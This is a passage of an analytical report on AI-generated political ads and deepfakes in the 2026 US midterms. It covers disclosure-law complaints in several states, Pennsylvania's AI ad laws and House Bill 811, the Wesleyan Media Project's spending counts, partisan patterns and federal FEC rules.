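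The office was also investigating in July whether Brooke West, a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission, had used AI-generated pictures of herself. A consultant tied to a rival's campaign had complained on 17 April, according to Bend Source's *Deschutes County candidate accused of illegal AI fake out on campaign website*. The complaint came a month before the primary, so the shortage of time in Lockwood's case can't be the only reason these investigations ran past election day.

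A third Oregon complaint concerned a much more believable picture. "Don't Rank Julia", a committee opposing Julia Brim-Edwards's campaign for chair of Multnomah County, had posted a photograph in which she looks grey and joyless. It closely resembles a frame from a 2023 television interview, with the same clothes and a similar background, but she never has that expression in the interview, and the leaves behind her are brown instead of green. Bobbie Regan, a political consultant who had donated to Brim-Edwards, filed the complaint on 19 October and wrote that the picture made Brim-Edwards look 15 to 20 years older than she was.

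There was good evidence of AI use in this case. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) found that the picture's metadata, the technical information stored in the file, included the words "made with Google AI", and two detection services also identified AI use. Diane Goodwin, a major donor to the committee, said the designer had told her it was "edited in Photoshop, not AI". Even if that were true, it might not be a defence, because Bend Source describes the law as also covering technology similar to AI. Unlike Lockwood's videos, the picture could fool a reasonable person, and there is an original to compare it with.

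The committee removed the picture from its website after OPB told Goodwin about the complaint on 20 October, but it was still on Instagram the next day. The website removal was the fastest correction in the three states, and it followed a reporter's questions rather than an official decision.

### From complaint to decision

| Case | Complaint | Time left before the vote | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
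| Brooke West's pictures, Oregon | 17 April | 32 days (primary) | Under investigation in July |
| Lockwood's videos, Oregon | 15 May | 4 days (primary) | Under investigation in August |
| Michigan Values PAC's ad about Brink | By 23 June | About six weeks (primary) | No decision reported |
| Blakeman's videos, New York | 10 August | 85 days | No decision reported |
| The Brim-Edwards picture, Oregon | 19 October | 15 days | Partly withdrawn by 21 October |

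Oregon accepted complaints from people who did not appear in the material, such as Doyle and Regan, and in New York Jacobs complained about ads that depicted Hochul. But each of these complainants was a candidate, a party official, or a supporter or associate of a rival campaign, which made it easy for sponsors to dismiss the complaints as politics. Relying on complaints also means that a case starts only if someone who knows the law complains. Doyle learned about Oregon's rules because she was running for office.

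State laws often also let candidates sue over unlabelled AI ads that target them, according to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*. Few seem to have done so. Jackson found only one use of Michigan's law, a lawsuit by a state Senate candidate who objected to being wrongly portrayed. There is no report that Hochul, Bynum or Kotek sued. A lawsuit would have given the videos more publicity, and Bynum and Kotek did not even comment on Lockwood's.

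Proof was a bigger obstacle, though what had to be proved varied. In the Brink case, the complainant first had to show that the sponsor had used AI. Blakeman admitted using it, so the dispute was over whether his videos were deceptive or satirical. The satire exemptions help the makers of the most extravagant ads, with good reason, since a law that punished every unlabelled caricature of a governor would restrict a lot of ordinary political humour. But the exemptions also force election officials to judge whether a politician's ad is really satire, in the middle of a campaign and usually at the request of the other side, which may make them slow to rule.

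The penalties gave sponsors little reason to worry. In Oregon, investigators must first conclude that a sponsor broke the law and then persuade a judge, who can impose a fine of up to $10,000. Axios wrote that Lockwood could face prosecution, but the section heading in the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute* calls a civil penalty the "exclusive remedy", so the case would not be criminal. A $10,000 fine is substantial for a losing candidate with a small campaign, but an outside group could easily absorb it. Michigan Values PAC, for example, spent more than 36 times as much on its cable ads against Brink. Jacobs's objection to Blakeman's public funding could have had a larger effect if the board had acted on it, because losing matching funds during a campaign would limit a candidate's spending before the vote.

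A fine after election day can't correct what voters saw, but Oregon's bill also allowed the Secretary of State to seek an injunction, a court order that could stop an ad during the campaign. There is no report that the office sought one against Lockwood, and it had almost no time to do so. Oregonians vote by mail, so many had probably returned their ballots before Doyle complained. The Oregon Legislature requires the office to examine a complaint "immediately", but an investigation and court proceedings may still follow.

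New York's board had much more time. Jacobs complained 12 weeks before the election, after Blakeman had been posting AI-generated videos for more than seven months. The board did not need to prove that he had used AI, and it could have compared the labelled videos with the unlabelled ones. It could have accepted his satire defence for all, some or none of the videos. Blakeman and other campaigns in the state would then have known which videos needed a notice.

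## The Pennsylvania governor's race: an AI-generated Josh Shapiro

In October 2026 the campaign of Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, released an attack ad with a deepfake of the Democratic incumbent, Josh Shapiro. The fake Shapiro recites alleged scandals, so the accusations sound like a confession, as they do in the Ossoff video. A narrator also brings up "big beautiful data centers".

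The ad was out by 21 October, when Pittsburgh's CBS station covered it in *AI-generated political ads have appeared in Pennsylvania* (CBS News). Six days later, Roach (2026) reported in *Pa. law doesn't regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads* that the ad was raising questions about whether such deepfakes were legal. Many Pennsylvanians had reason to be confused, because Shapiro had signed a law on 22 October requiring AI disclaimers in some ads.

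### Earlier images and the gap in spending

Garrity, the state treasurer, had been using AI images against Shapiro for a year. In October 2025 she posted a cartoonish picture of him holding a to-do list, with a cross next to "get a budget done" and a tick next to "book another out of state fundraiser". WPSU (2025) reported that he had attended fundraisers in New Jersey and Massachusetts while Pennsylvania went months without a budget, and thought the picture would be difficult to mistake for the real Shapiro. That autumn her campaign also posted an AI-generated image of him in front of the Hollywood sign with a "Newsom Shapiro 2028" placard, presenting him and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as a future presidential ticket (Spotlight PA, 2026).

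Doug Mastriano, a Republican state senator, posted mock magazine covers in 2025 that also attacked Shapiro over the late budget. Mastriano did not confirm that he had used AI, but Spotlight PA noticed indecipherable words on the covers, a common flaw in AI-generated pictures.

Garrity's campaign had also hinted at scandals before. The Washington Examiner's *Stacy Garrity’s campaign releases new ominous ad targeting Josh Shapiro* describes a 90-second video, styled like a trailer for a streaming series, in which a mysterious woman searches through documents and digital files. The video cryptically suggested that Garrity had enough damaging material to defeat Shapiro.

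Garrity had little money to put such material on television. *Have you seen a Garrity ad?* (Wolfson, 2026) reports that by late September Shapiro had spent $13.5 million on television ads and Garrity $204,000, a ratio of about 66 to 1. The ratio was 43 to 1 when Wolfson combined broadcast and digital buys. Since AI does not make air time cheaper, a campaign this far behind may get much of a deepfake's value from news coverage. CBS News and Roach both illustrated their stories with a still from the October ad, so their audiences saw the synthetic Shapiro without Garrity paying for it.

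### The data center line

Data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, had become a liability for both candidates. City & State PA (2026) reported that Shapiro had declared Pennsylvania "all in on AI" after Amazon announced it would build there. Garrity said in a 2025 radio interview that "we need to deregulate" data center development. She had also called "very rural" parts of the state "perfect places to put data centers".

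As the public turned against the projects, both candidates tempered their enthusiasm, according to *Where Shapiro and Garrity stand on Pennsylvania data centers* (Huangpu, 2026). Garrity called for a pause in development. She said Shapiro had been "the biggest cheerleader" for data centers "until he wasn't", and accused him of a "huge, massive flip-flop". Shapiro's spokesman, Manuel Bonder, replied that Garrity had a "long record of supporting completely unregulated data center development" (WITF, 2026).

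Shapiro took his toughest position on 18 August, when he issued an executive order on data centers. The state Senate had not acted on his milder proposals in May, according to Axios' *The stakes of Josh Shapiro's data center pivot* (2026). The order removed data centers from the state's fast-track permitting programme. It also required developers to plan to pay the full cost of their electricity, show how they would limit water use, and win local approval before seeking state approval. Shapiro called these the "strictest guardrails in the nation", but Fortune (2026) noted that he had not imposed a moratorium on permits.

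An October ad that tied Shapiro to data centers had a basis in what he had said a year earlier, but it poorly reflected his current policy. The candidate behind it had been at least as enthusiastic about them. The word "beautiful" makes the line sound sarcastic, and "big beautiful" recalls President Trump's name for his tax bill.

Stacy Garrity's campaign set out its case on data centers at greater length on its website, where it made three main charges.

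The first claim was that Shapiro "cut a back room deal with Amazon". Shapiro promoted the Amazon investment openly, but that does not show how the state negotiated it. The short statement on the website contains no evidence about the negotiations either.

The campaign also accused him of having "cashed in for himself" by collecting more than $5 million from out-of-state donors "with ties to the data centers he allowed". In August Garrity asked him to return the money, and City & State PA listed the main gifts:

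| Donor | Amount | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Duda | $3 million | Her husband is president of Arista Networks, which makes networking equipment and software for data centers |
| Reid Hoffman | $2 million | Co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board |
| John Fish | $500,000 | Suffolk Construction |
| NorthPoint Development | $100,000 | The company itself |

Duda and Hoffman gave almost 90% of this money. Both have links to companies that could profit from data centers, but City & State PA noted that not all the donors were data center developers. A gift from someone in the technology industry is weak evidence of a tie to specific Pennsylvania projects. The campaign's website also mentions $250,000 from the contractor for Amazon's development in the north-east of the state, which would be a much closer connection. But all of these gifts were campaign contributions,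 and the website calls them that, so the phrase "for himself" wrongly suggests that Shapiro pocketed the money.

The third charge, that Shapiro "acts only when facing backlash", is fairer. His position hardened as opinion turned, although so did Garrity's. The scale of what he had "allowed" is also easy to overestimate. Citing figures from Shapiro's office, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that only six data centers were under construction since the Amazon announcement and that ten had received at least one state permit approval.

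Shapiro had attacked Garrity on the same subject with recordings of her own voice. His campaign's ad called her "Pennsylvania's #1 fan of data centers" and played a series of clips, including one in which she says there are "a lot of areas where you can put data centers", according to T&D World's *PA Governor's Race is Latest to Heat Up Over Data Center Policy*. Selected clips can hide a candidate's later change of mind, but they prove that she said the words, whereas a deepfake of Shapiro can't prove what he said even if some of its claims are true.

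In August, Spotlight PA's *Data center politics take over PA midterms* (2026) found that candidates in at least 20 competitive Pennsylvania legislative races were also taking positions on data centers. One ad used ominous music and a menacing voice-over to claim that "data center insiders" had "bankrolled" Chris Thomas, a Democratic candidate for the state Senate. It based this on his paid work for an engineering firm that had consulted on an Amazon proposal. Thomas's campaign said his work was unrelated and came years later. Like Garrity's claim about donors, the ad exaggerated a real financial connection, and it did so without a deepfake.

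### Two kinds of advertising

Pennsylvania's new disclosure law for AI-generated ads is about selling goods and services. Two reports available within days of Garrity's ad were therefore both right, though they seemed to contradict each other. Roach reported in a headline that state law did not regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads, while CBS News' *Pennsylvania one of the first states to require disclosures on AI-generated ads* announced the new law.

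Shapiro signed the Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act (Act 99 of 2026, originally Senate Bill 806) on 22 October. Advertisers must disclose AI-generated or significantly modified content when they use it in a way that creates a false impression of the "nature, origin or authenticity of the goods or services being advertised". This would apply, for example, to a restaurant that advertises its food with AI-generated pictures of dishes it doesn't serve. The disclosure must appear when consumers first see the content, and a court can fine a violator up to $3,000, according to *Pennsylvania AI ads law* (Stanciuc, 2026).

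The act could not have applied to Garrity's ad, because a candidate for governor is not a product or a consumer service. The act also exempts parody, satire, commentary and criticism, and an attack on a governor's record is at least criticism. It does not take effect until 21 December, seven weeks after the election.

Some of the confusion came from the law's own supporters. WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026) reported that Shapiro claimed in a Facebook post that the law covered "any advertisement in the Commonwealth that uses AI technology". The bill's sponsor, the Democratic state senator Nick Pisciottano, had also described it in broad terms, though he later told WHYY that it was "specific to AI-generated content that creates a false consumer perception". His office had been clearer in May, describing the bill in Pennsylvania Senate Democrats' *AI Transparency*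 (2026) as concerning content "used for the sale of consumer goods and services".

Even for commercial ads, the law is narrower and less certain than Shapiro's post suggested. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry had backed an amendment to narrow the bill's scope and add exemptions, according to Riggleman (2026), in *PA Chamber memo*. *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, argues that it is unclear whether using AI to depict a product is enough to create a "false" perception, or whether the ad must also misrepresent the product in some other way. One state senator complained during the debate that the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what", but neither the House nor the Senate changed the wording.

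Shapiro had signed an earlier law on deepfakes, Act 35, in July 2025. It created the crime of digital forgery, which covers making or distributing a fake likeness of a real person with intent to defraud or injure someone. The law responds to fraud and abuse, such as scams that use a cloned voice to ask a relative for money. It applies all year and has no special rules for campaigns. A prosecutor could perhaps argue that an attack ad is meant to injure its target, but every attack ad is meant to harm an opponent's reputation, and treating that as criminal intent would raise serious free-speech problems.

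### House Bill 811

The legislature already had a bill aimed at ads like Garrity's. House Bill 811, whose lead sponsor was Philadelphia Democrat Tarik Khan, would require campaign ads to disclose deepfakes during the 90 days before an election. WITF (2025) reported that the House passed it unanimously in June 2025. According to Pennsylvania House Democrats, its supporters included Common Cause of Pennsylvania, the technology firm Unisys and Shapiro's administration.

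The House committee's amended version of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of a Candidate Prevention Act* (2025) defines a deepfake as a depiction "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something a person said or did, when the person did not say or do it. The makers must also have relied mainly on technology rather than a human impersonator. Garrity's cartoon of Shapiro with a clipboard would not qualify as a deepfake because nobody would take it for a photograph.

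The October ad would be a harder case. Garrity could argue that no reasonable person would believe a governor had listed his own scandals in an opponent's ad. Shapiro could reply that the test depends on how real he looks and sounds, and that many viewers see only part of an ad. Lockwood's videos raised a similar question in Oregon, but a deepfake of a governor talking is much more plausible than one of a governor with glowing eyes.

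A sponsor could avoid liability by including a disclosure, but the bill requires much more than the small print in most of this election's ads. In a video, the notice would have to stay on screen throughout, be read aloud at the beginning and end, and state that the ad contains deepfake content and depicts "speech or conduct that did not occur". Paxton's notice would not qualify because it appeared only after 20 seconds. The NRSC's "AI GENERATED" label on its Talarico ad would also fail, since it was not read aloud and did not tell viewers that the performance never happened.

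The sponsor would also have to embed tamper-evident information in the file about who created the deepfake, who edited it and what digital technology they used. This could help reporters and investigators who now rely on detection tools, as in the dispute over Bridget Brink in Michigan, but the requirement applies only to ads that carry a disclosure.

The bill is also stricter about satire than the laws in New York and Oregon. It exempts satire and parody only if they depend on a person's ability to impersonate the candidate, not on technology. A comedian in a Shapiro wig would be exempt, but a realistic deepfake would need a notice even if everyone agreed it was a joke. Judges would therefore not have to decide whether a politician's ad is really satire, only whether it is realistic. The rule would also burden some legitimate political humour, because a spoken warning at the start can spoil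 a joke.

Under the bill, a candidate could sue the sponsor, and a court could order the ad taken down immediately, while the case was pending. During a campaign, that could be more useful than a complaint to an election office that takes months to investigate. The court could also fine the sponsor for each day the ad ran, up to $15,000 a day for an ad about a municipal candidate, $50,000 for a state candidate and $250,000 for a federal one. It could double these amounts for a super PAC. Broadcasters, newspapers and online platforms that carried someone else's ad would not be liable.

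If the bill had been in force and a court had found that Garrity's ad violated it, the fines for running the ad for 13 days, from 21 October until the day before the election, could have reached $650,000. That is more than three times what Garrity had spent on television ads by late September, and 65 times Oregon's maximum fine. Garrity could have run the same ad without penalty under the bill if she had included the full notice.

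The bill went to the state Senate's Communications and Technology Committee on 24 June 2025, according to Plural's *HB 811*, and LegiList's *HB 811* shows no later action. In May 2026 the same committee unanimously approved the bill on commercial ads, which requires a notice on some misleading pictures of food. When that bill became law in October, Pennsylvania still did not require a notice on a deepfake of its governor.

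| Measure | What it covers | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 35 of 2025 | Fake likenesses made or distributed with intent to defraud or injure | All year | Law since July 2025 |
| Act 99 of 2026 | AI content that gives consumers a false impression of goods or services | All year, from 21 December 2026 | Signed on 22 October 2026 |
| House Bill 811 | Realistic deepfakes in campaign ads without a full disclosure | The 90 days before an election | Passed the House in June 2025, but not law when Garrity's ad ran |

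Roach reported a week before the election that some people still hoped to change the law. Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November. Bills that had not passed by then expired, so their supporters must reintroduce them in 2027.

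## How many ads there were, who paid for them and how many were labelled

The Wesleyan Media Project's count, the last detailed national one, found 220 AI-generated ads up to 11 October, on which advertisers had spent more than $137 million. Republican sponsors had paid for 81% of the ads, and only 27% had an AI disclaimer, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. The count ended before Stacy Garrity's deepfake of Josh Shapiro appeared. A higher total of $187 million appeared in November, with much less explanation of how it was calculated.

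### How the researchers count

Sponsors do not have to tell any national body when they use AI in an ad, so the project's researchers have to look for it. They search for ads with AI disclaimers and follow reports of AI use from news outlets and AdImpact, a commercial ad-tracking firm. Their coders also flag ads that look AI-generated, and the team confirms these before adding them to the list, though the Wesleyan Media Project's September release does not explain how.

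The project then takes AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent on each ad. The AI count covers ads on broadcast television, streaming television and digital platforms. If the researchers know that an ad contains any AI-generated material, they include all of its estimated spending in the total.

Some of the growth in the list reflects better searching. When the Wesleyan Media Project published its first count in May, its coders had just started work and had not caught up with recent ads, so the list relied mostly on disclaimers and press reports. By September the coders were regularly adding ads, and some of the later additions may have run before May. But sponsors were also clearly making more of these ads. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, said in its May release that 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April.

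### The totals

The first two rows below come from the project's own releases. The October figures come from Greenwood and Rogelberg's report on the project's third count, and the November figures come from Deck. Each average is spending divided by the number of ads.

| Count | Ads | Spending | Average per ad | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors | No AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
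| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 | 70% of ads | 18% of ads | 52% of ads |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | $488,000 | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 11% of ads, 14% of spending | 69% of ads, 78% of spending |
| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million | $623,000 | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 12% of ads | 73% of ads |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | Unknown | 90%, reportedly of ads | Not given | Not given |

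Independent candidates and groups without a clear party leaning sponsored the remaining ads.

Between the September and October counts, the list grew by 56 ads and spending rose by about $57 million, or roughly $1 million per added ad. Some of that money probably went to running ads already on the list, so the new ads may have cost less than that on average. The averages are also a poor guide to spending on a typical ad, since a few heavily aired ones can raise them.

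The autumn increase was more gradual than the publication dates suggest. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026), published by the project's directors on 6 October, still used the September total. The project published the figure of $137 million nine days later, but the rise had taken more than five weeks.

### Where the $187 million comes from

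Deck reported the $187 million in a one-paragraph item and credited Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact. Tuquero had earlier fact-checked the Citizens for Sanity ads in Texas. Deck did not say who compiled the total or how.

Deck's $187 million total is probably an update of the Wesleyan count. The count would have had to grow by $50 million in the last three weeks of the campaign, faster than in the previous five weeks. That is plausible, because overall ad spending was also rising in most of the top Senate races in late October. Deck also reported that spending was more than 3,000 times higher than in the previous cycle, which implies a 2024 total of no more than about $62,000. This is stronger evidence, because the Wesleyan Media Project had found less than $50,000 for that cycle, according to Greenwood.

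However, the project does not seem to have published a post-election AI count. The newest item on the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) releases page is dated 30 October and concerns ads about government ethics. Tuquero may have got an updated figure directly from the researchers, but without a published method, the $187 million may not be comparable with the earlier totals.

The report that Republican-affiliated groups sponsored 90% of the ads is also doubtful. In October they had sponsored about 178 of the 220 ads on the Wesleyan list. To reach 90%, they would have needed to release about 200 more ads in three weeks while nobody else released any. The figure is much more plausible as a share of spending, because they would have needed to pay for only about 95% of the additional $50 million. Either the item gave a share of spending as a share of ads, or Tuquero's count differed from Wesleyan's.

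Spending certainly rose enormously, but the exact multiple is unreliable. The increase is 3,000-fold mainly because the 2024 figure is so small, and that figure may be too low. In 2023 Never Back Down, the super PAC supporting Ron DeSantis, planned to include its ad with an AI-generated Trump voice in a seven-figure ad buy. If even a tenth of that money went to the ad, it cost more than the Wesleyan total for the whole cycle. The researchers may have left it out because of its date or because they did not know the cost. The project described its AI tracking as "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so it may not have searched the 2024 ads as carefully.

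### The share of all political advertising

AI-generated ads accounted for only a small share of ad spending. In late May, the $19.7 million was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion sponsors had spent on ads in congressional and governors' races. The September total was at most 2.7%, because spending in those races had already reached $2.98 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), and must have been higher when the project published its second AI count.

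The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) gives the nearest total for October, reporting that ad spending had passed $7 billion by the 25th. The $137 million is about 2% of that, or slightly more after allowing for the two weeks between the counts. The share therefore seems to have roughly doubled after May, but it may not have risen much during the autumn, when spending on other ads was also climbing fast.

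Total spending for the cycle was $12.06 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). If the $187 million is right, the final share is lower, at about 1.6%. The $12.06 billion seems to cover a wider range of contests than the Wesleyan totals, so the fall from 2% probably doesn't mean that AI became less popular.

A much higher estimate, reported in Wilkins's *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (2026), was that nearly a quarter of spending on midterm ads had gone to AI-generated ones. If so, all midterm advertising would have cost less than $600 million, but ads in Senate races alone cost $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

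### How many had an AI disclaimer

The labelled share of ads fell from 48% (about 16 ads) in May to 31% (about 51) in September and 27% (about 59) in October. Only about eight of the 56 ads added between the last two counts, or one in seven, had a disclaimer.

This does not prove that sponsors became less open, because in May the researchers were finding many of the ads by searching for disclaimers, which probably overrepresented labelled ads. As the coders worked through more of the year's advertising, they could find ads whose sponsors had not mentioned AI. Some of the bias must remain, because labelled ads are easier to find. An unlabelled ad gets onto the list only if a coder, a reporter or AdImpact notices that it used AI. The labelled share of all ads that used AI was therefore probably below 27%.

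In September, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 for each unlabelled ad and $350,000 for each labelled one. Viewers were therefore probably less likely to see a disclaimer than the count of ads suggests. The release does not explain the difference in spending. Sponsors may have hidden the use of AI in their most expensive ads, or those ads may have run more often in states that did not require a notice.

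An ad without a disclaimer was not necessarily illegal or misleading. Only 30 states required some kind of notice, Greenwood reported, and laws such as New York's apply only to deceptive material. An ad that showed an AI-generated factory for two seconds might not need a disclaimer anywhere. A count of deepfakes without disclaimers would be more useful, but the published figures do not separate deepfakes from other uses of AI.

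They also don't rate how noticeable the disclaimers are. The faint "AI GENERATED" that Hany Farid missed in the NRSC's Talarico ad and the spoken notice in Front Line Action's ad in Michigan would both count as labels. The 27% is the share of ads with any notice, and the share whose viewers noticed it must be smaller.

### What the totals leave out

The researchers say all their totals are undercounts, mainly because they miss inconspicuous uses of AI. They could also miss a very good deepfake that showed something believable and drew no complaints.

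The spending totals also leave out most posts that campaigns didn't pay to promote, because AdImpact has no spending to record for them. Even a deepfake as widely viewed as the NRSC's Schumer video can therefore add very little to the total. Ken Paxton's campaign released "King James" in early September but spent almost nothing on advertising between 8 and 27 September, apart from about $800,000 that it coordinated with the Republican Party, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's releases page.

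Counts of ads are even less likely to include videos made by supporters. In Los Angeles, AI-generated videos promoted Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who was running for mayor. One portrayed him as Batman fighting the incumbent as the Joker, according to The Donut's *AI deepfakes gain popularity ahead of the midterms* (2026). Fans rather than the campaign made such videos, so there was often no sponsor to name and no ad buy to include in spending totals. The videos can still work as attack ads by making one candidate a hero and the other a villain, though the superhero costumes make it unlikely that anyone would take the Batman video for real footage.

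### What the totals may overstate

The totals include much more than deepfakes. Rogelberg noted that the uses of AI in the counted ads ranged from replacing stock footage of a handshake to recreating a candidate's likeness. If a sponsor spent $2 million on an otherwise conventional ad with three seconds of AI-generated scenery, all $2 million could enter the total. Nobody has published a figure for deepfakes alone, and headlines about $137 million of AI-generated ads may lead readers to think all of that money was spent on ads showing fake opponents.

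Most of the money also went to television stations and online platforms rather than to making the ads. The $137 million measures how heavily sponsors promoted ads containing AI, and many would presumably have bought the same air time for a different ad if AI had not been available.

The totals are almost certainly too low as a measure of how often campaigns used AI. They could be too high as a measure of how much campaigns spent on showing opponents in invented scenes, because the money for minor uses included in them may exceed the money for deepfakes the researchers missed.

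### Ads from Democratic sponsors

Democrats sponsored far fewer of the ads than Republicans did, with about six in the May count, 18 in September and 26 in October. Spending on the 18 Democratic ads in the September count was about $11 million, or $620,000 each, compared with about $500,000 for each Republican ad.

A video from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman who ran for governor, showed an AI-generated likeness of him boxing President Trump. The narrator said that Gottheimer had "been fighting for people all his life" and had worked for Presidents Clinton and Obama (Caldwell, 2026, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*). Like Paxton's video of John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, it showed a figure of speech literally. Few people would believe that a congressman had fought the president in a ring, and the video was mainly an advertisement for Gottheimer.

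Harry Dunn's carnival scene and Esther Kim Varet's AI actors were similarly playful. The AI-generated video against Elise Stefanik in New York was closer to the Republican attacks because it ridiculed a real opponent. None of these examples appears to show a Republican making an invented confession, as the fake Jon Ossoff did. However, journalists chose the examples, and the Wesleyan releases do not describe every Democratic ad, so there may have been harsher ones.

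The party figures classify ads by sponsor, not target. Republicans often used AI against each other, so the 81% of ads from Republican sponsors is not the share that attacked Democrats. In Kentucky's 4th congressional district, the super PACs on both sides of the Massie race supported Republicans. In Maine, an ad showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's May release.

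### Why Republicans ran most of the ads

In October there were nearly seven Republican ads on the list for every Democratic one. The parties' budgets explain only part of the gap in spending. Republicans outspent Democrats on advertising in this cycle for the first time in more than a decade, according to the CNBC report quoted by Political Wire, but their overall advantage was much smaller than their advantage in AI-generated ads. They accounted for about 58% of the party spending on Senate ads in the two weeks to 11 October, and 88% of the spending on AI-generated ads over the whole cycle to that date.

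Republicans also got less air time for their money. Ridout pointed out in the Wesleyan Media Project's October release that Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more per ad. Democrats could therefore air a comparable number of Senate ads on broadcast television for less money. If the same was true of AI-generated ads, the 88% overstates the Republican share of the AI-generated ads viewers saw.

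Ridout attributes the gap to Republicans' more favourable view of AI. He told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their supporters will react. He thinks Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI-generated ads because Trump and other Republican leaders have championed AI.

Polls support this only weakly. In a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 22% of Republicans thought AI was mostly good and 27% thought it mostly bad, which is slightly negative but less sceptical than Americans in general. A Gallup poll that Rogelberg cited was about data centers rather than ads, and it found a modest difference between the parties, with 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed to data centers in their area.

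The explanation is weakest for deepfakes. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to use AI to show an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Since only 5% did not say this, the great majority of Republicans must have objected too. Republican consultants may have expected their voters to forgive such ads anyway, or cared more about how the ads affected other people.

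Differences among the professionals behind the ads seem more important. Axios reported that many Democratic operatives were still wary of AI in April, while Republican strategists were already using it to simulate voters' reactions to events such as the Iran war and to scan social media for opinion trends. People who use AI for research every day may find it natural to use it in ads too.

A survey of consultants by the same association also found a partisan gap, with more Republicans than Democrats reporting that they used AI daily. But 83% of all respondents used it at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. Unless very few Democrats took part, most of the Democratic consultants must have been regular users too, so lack of familiarity can't be the main reason they made so few AI-generated ads. They may, however, have been using AI for emails and data rather than for ads.

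Some Democrats deliberately avoided AI, betting that voters' dislike of fabricated content would make it a liability for Republicans, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). James Talarico promoted one of his October videos as "made by humans — not AI", so at least one prominent campaign saw an advantage in abstaining. It is harder to tell how many others had planned to abstain and how many had just started late and then presented that as a principle.

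PolitiFact cited a November 2025 study that found campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the public and the media. That helps explain why both parties used so little of it in 2024. Republican sponsors seem to have lost this fear sooner, perhaps because the White House and the NRSC were posting AI-generated videos without obvious consequences. Mike Collins's campaign cited both as precedents when it defended its Ossoff video.

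Republicans may also have had more use for invented scenes. The New York Times, as excerpted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), reported that AI had let them show their opponents alongside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A Democrat in a conservative state has good reason to avoid being photographed with either of them, so real pictures may not exist.

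Democrats had an equivalent figure in Trump, but Republicans were already advertising their ties to him. The Wesleyan Media Project found that by August, nearly two-thirds of Republican ad airings in federal races featured Trump, almost always favorably. Democrats who wanted to link a Republican to Trump could often use real footage, sometimes from the Republican's own ads.

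## What federal law, the courts, broadcasters and platforms allowed

No federal statute required sponsors to put an AI disclaimer on a political ad in 2026. Two federal agencies had considered AI-generated ads before the 2024 election, but neither ended up requiring a notice. Most states had passed their own laws, and federal judges had ruled against two of those states by February 2026. The state, the office at stake and the outlet therefore determined whether a sponsor could run a deepfake of an opponent and what notice the ad needed.

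### Federal law

The Federal Election Campaign Act's ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" prohibits candidates and their agents from pretending to speak, write or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages them. It also prohibits anyone from pretending to represent a candidate or party to solicit contributions. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for a rule making clear that the ban covers deliberately deceptive AI-generated content. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and voted on 19 September 2024 not to begin work on one, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

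Instead, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) adopted an interpretive rule describing the existing ban as "technology neutral", meaning that it applies to a deepfake just as it does to a forged signature. The vote was 5–1, with Democrat Ellen Weintraub opposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024). An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads the law. It does not bind campaigns, as The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) pointed out, but the statute does.

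The statute covers few of the ads in this cycle because it concerns who authorised a message, not whether the message is true. Mike Collins, a federal candidate, made Ossoff appear to say damaging things, but he released the video as his own ad, so he could argue that he had never pretended to speak for Ossoff's campaign. Brian Shortsleeve's mock radio ad, in which a cloned Maura Healey announces her own re-election campaign, looks more like the conduct the statute describes, but Healey was running for governor, and the federal act covers only federal elections. The ban on damaging misrepresentation also doesn't apply to an outside group such as MAGA KY unless the group is acting as a candidate's agent.

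Public Citizen had wanted a broader reading of the law. Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, replied that the commission could not prohibit "deliberately false AI-generated content in campaign ads" because Congress had not given it the authority.

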